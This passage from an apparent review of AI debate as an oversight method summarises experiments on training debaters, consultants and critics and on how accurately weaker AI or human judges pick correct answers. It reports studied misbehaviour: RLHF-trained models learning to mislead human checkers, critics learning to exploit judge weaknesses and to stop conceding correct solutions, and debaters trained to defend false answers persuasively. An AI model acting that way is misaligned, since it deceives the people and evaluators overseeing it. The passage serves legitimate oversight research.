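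The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67% afterwards. On new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the untrained one (p < 10⁻⁶).

Training improved the judge's accuracy much less than it improved the debater's persuasiveness. The trained debater beat the untrained one in 82.5% of direct matches. Most of what it learned must therefore have helped it defend wrong answers nearly as well as right ones. The judge was right in 77% of debates on average across all versions of the debater. In the simple model of the quality gap, a four-point rise around that level means the gap grew by only about 0.2.

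Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, using the same method but without an opponent. The judge went from siding with them 36% of the time to 50%, but it became no more accurate. During training, the debaters nearly doubled how much they quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. When another AI model judged the arguments, it ranked the different versions of the debater almost exactly as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which means that much of what they had learned worked on one judge but not the other.

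### Does an opponent in training help when nobody can reply?

Debate's lead over consultancy could come from training against an opponent, from the replies, or simply from hearing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues separated these by giving the judge the consultants' arguments in different ways:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
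| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A two-turn debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate came from hearing both sides, which requires neither replies nor training against an opponent. The other two points could have come from either the replies or the training.

The researchers trained new models, some as debaters and some as consultants, to argue for a single turn. A single-turn debate looks exactly like two opposing consultants' arguments read together, so the only difference is how the models learned to argue. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, and the difference was significant for all but the last version of the consultants.

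This is the most direct evidence that training can improve single-turn simultaneous debate. A consultant is rewarded if its argument sounds convincing by itself, and an unsupported claim may be enough. A debater is rewarded if its argument seems better than a rival's, and an unsupported claim looks weak next to a well-chosen quotation. The debater learns this during training and still makes better arguments when it cannot see its opponent's.

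With debaters trained this way, the AI judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with their most persuasive debaters, AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate after that. Khan and colleagues used three rounds in their main experiments only to give each debater time to criticise its opponent and defend itself.

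### When a model argues against its own view

If one model writes both arguments, it has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when they were assigned the wrong answer. The researchers adjusted the instructions to reduce this, and chose wrong answers that were plausible enough to defend. Some of the advantage of true answers in debates between AI models may therefore come from the models' reluctance to argue for false ones, which training them to win could remove.

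In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how models argue for and against their own views. They collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas, and asked four models each question several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated one another for three turns, taking both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners.

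Models won more often when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate the one against the model's view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

The researchers took the first result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' views and needed less persuading. The researchers acknowledged that the judge's own beliefs could affect its verdicts. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage comes from arguing for the truth or for what the models believe.

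That difference matters whenever a model is mistaken. If a model argues better for what it believes, debate will help the judge when the model is right and mislead the judge when it is wrong. The AI's own verdict was wrong on two in five of the 280 sentences in DeepMind's experiment, so arguing better for what it believed would have helped judges very little.

Before training their debater against itself, Arnesen and colleagues asked it which answer it would rather defend on questions with correct answers, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on the questions where the model chose correctly and in 65.7% of debates on the others. So the true side still had an advantage, though a much smaller one, when the model would have preferred the false side. The model probably chose wrongly more often on hard questions, so difficulty rather than preference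 may explain the gap. Judges became more accurate with better debaters on both groups of questions.

### When only one side learns

A model trained on people's ratings can earn a good rating by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way to answer questions and write programs. The models learned to persuade the people checking their work even when it was wrong. This counts against the idea that better arguments will automatically help judges, because the training made false arguments more persuasive.

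Rewarding only correctness did not produce good arguments either. The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only if an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. The models were right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward gave the models no incentive to improve their explanations, which were often unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure.

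A debater therefore needs to know the right answer and be able to show a judge why it is right. Kenton and colleagues tried to teach the second skill directly in their 2026 experiments with mathematics problems. They gave a critic a fixed set of solutions and rewarded it whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the same model for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. So the critic could find out which solutions were wrong, but had trouble getting the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from.

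Training both sides together also seems to matter. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve problems while a critic that did not learn attacked its solutions. This worked no better than training without a critic.

### Training that improves the answers but not the judge

Two projects in 2026 used debate for its original purpose, training models to give better answers. In both, one model wrote a solution to a math problem, a critic attacked it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

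In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. This closed about 45% of the gap to 77.3%, the accuracy the model reached when they rewarded it for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers is only possible on questions with known answers.

Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, found a similar ranking of methods with a weak judge. Solutions became more accurate with a critic than without one, and most accurate when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With a stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. The researchers warned against relying too much on these comparisons, because each came from a single training run and they had put more work into the debate instructions than into the no-critic ones.

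Judges did not get better at judging in either project. Kenton and colleagues' critic only kept the judge's verdicts from becoming less reliable. In Wells and colleagues' longer debates, where each side had two turns, both the weak judge and the stronger one increasingly rejected correct solutions, even as the solutions improved. The critics in both projects learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge, although Kenton and colleagues largely prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words.

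Debate that improves the solutions but leaves the judge no better at recognising them may be acceptable for training. Wells and colleagues pointed out that a user would normally see only the finished solution, not a debate about it. But this kind of debate doesn't benefit a person who has to choose between two arguments.

The models that wrote the solutions could also abandon a wrong answer, which debaters with assigned answers can't do. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. The researchers suggested that this was an easier way to win. In single-turn simultaneous debate with assigned sides, one debater has to defend a false answer, so training can only teach it to defend that answer better.

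The critics were in a similar position, because they earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Some were told to confirm correct solutions, and at first they often did. By the end of training they rarely conceded, and they argued the same way as critics told to attack.

### Would trained debaters have helped the human judges?

The strongest evidence against blaming poor debaters comes from the New York University studies. The writers were experienced and earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, but judges still did no better with their arguments than with their quotations alone. If the only problem were a lack of skill at arguing, these writers' arguments should have helped judges at least a little.

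But the bonuses were five times as large for winning with a wrong answer, which may have led writers to work harder on the false arguments. When a model trains against a copy of itself, both sides compete for the same reward. The model can also learn from thousands of debates which evidence persuades a judge, while the writers had only a few minutes for each argument. Trained debaters might therefore achieve more than good human writers did.

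The experiments that made debaters more persuasive do not settle the question, because almost all of them used AI judges:

| Experiment | How the debaters improved | Turns | Judge | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Choosing between drafts | 3 | AI | Rose as debaters became more persuasive |
| Khan and colleagues | Choosing between drafts | 3 | People | Not tested, as all judges saw the best debaters |
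| Radhakrishnan | Training against a copy | 1 | AI | No clear change |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training against a copy | 1 or 2 | AI | Rose, by 4 points with two turns |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Training a solver and a critic together | Solution and critique | AI | Stayed about the same |
| Wells and colleagues | Training a solver and a critic together | Up to 2 each | AI | Fell with both judges when each side had 2 turns |

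No published experiment seems to have tested single-turn simultaneous debate with trained debaters and human judges. Radhakrishnan came closest and listed human judges as a next step. In the 2026 human experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading arguments from debaters with no training in debate, so debaters don't always need training to help judges who know little about the subject.

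AI judges are an uncertain substitute for people. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people were more accurate than AI judges in every format. People also tended to be underconfident, while the AI judges were overconfident. Trained debaters might therefore help people more than they help AI judges. But debaters that learn from an AI judge's verdicts may pick up habits that do not persuade people.

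A rough calculation suggests that any gain would be small for judges who can see the source. In the earlier example, a judge who was right 73% of the time without arguments fell to 71% after giving too much weight to two nearly equal arguments. If training widened the quality gap by 0.2, about as much as it did for Arnesen and colleagues, that judge would be right about 74% of the time. Even a study as large as the first one at New York University could easily miss that gain of about one percentage point over having no arguments.
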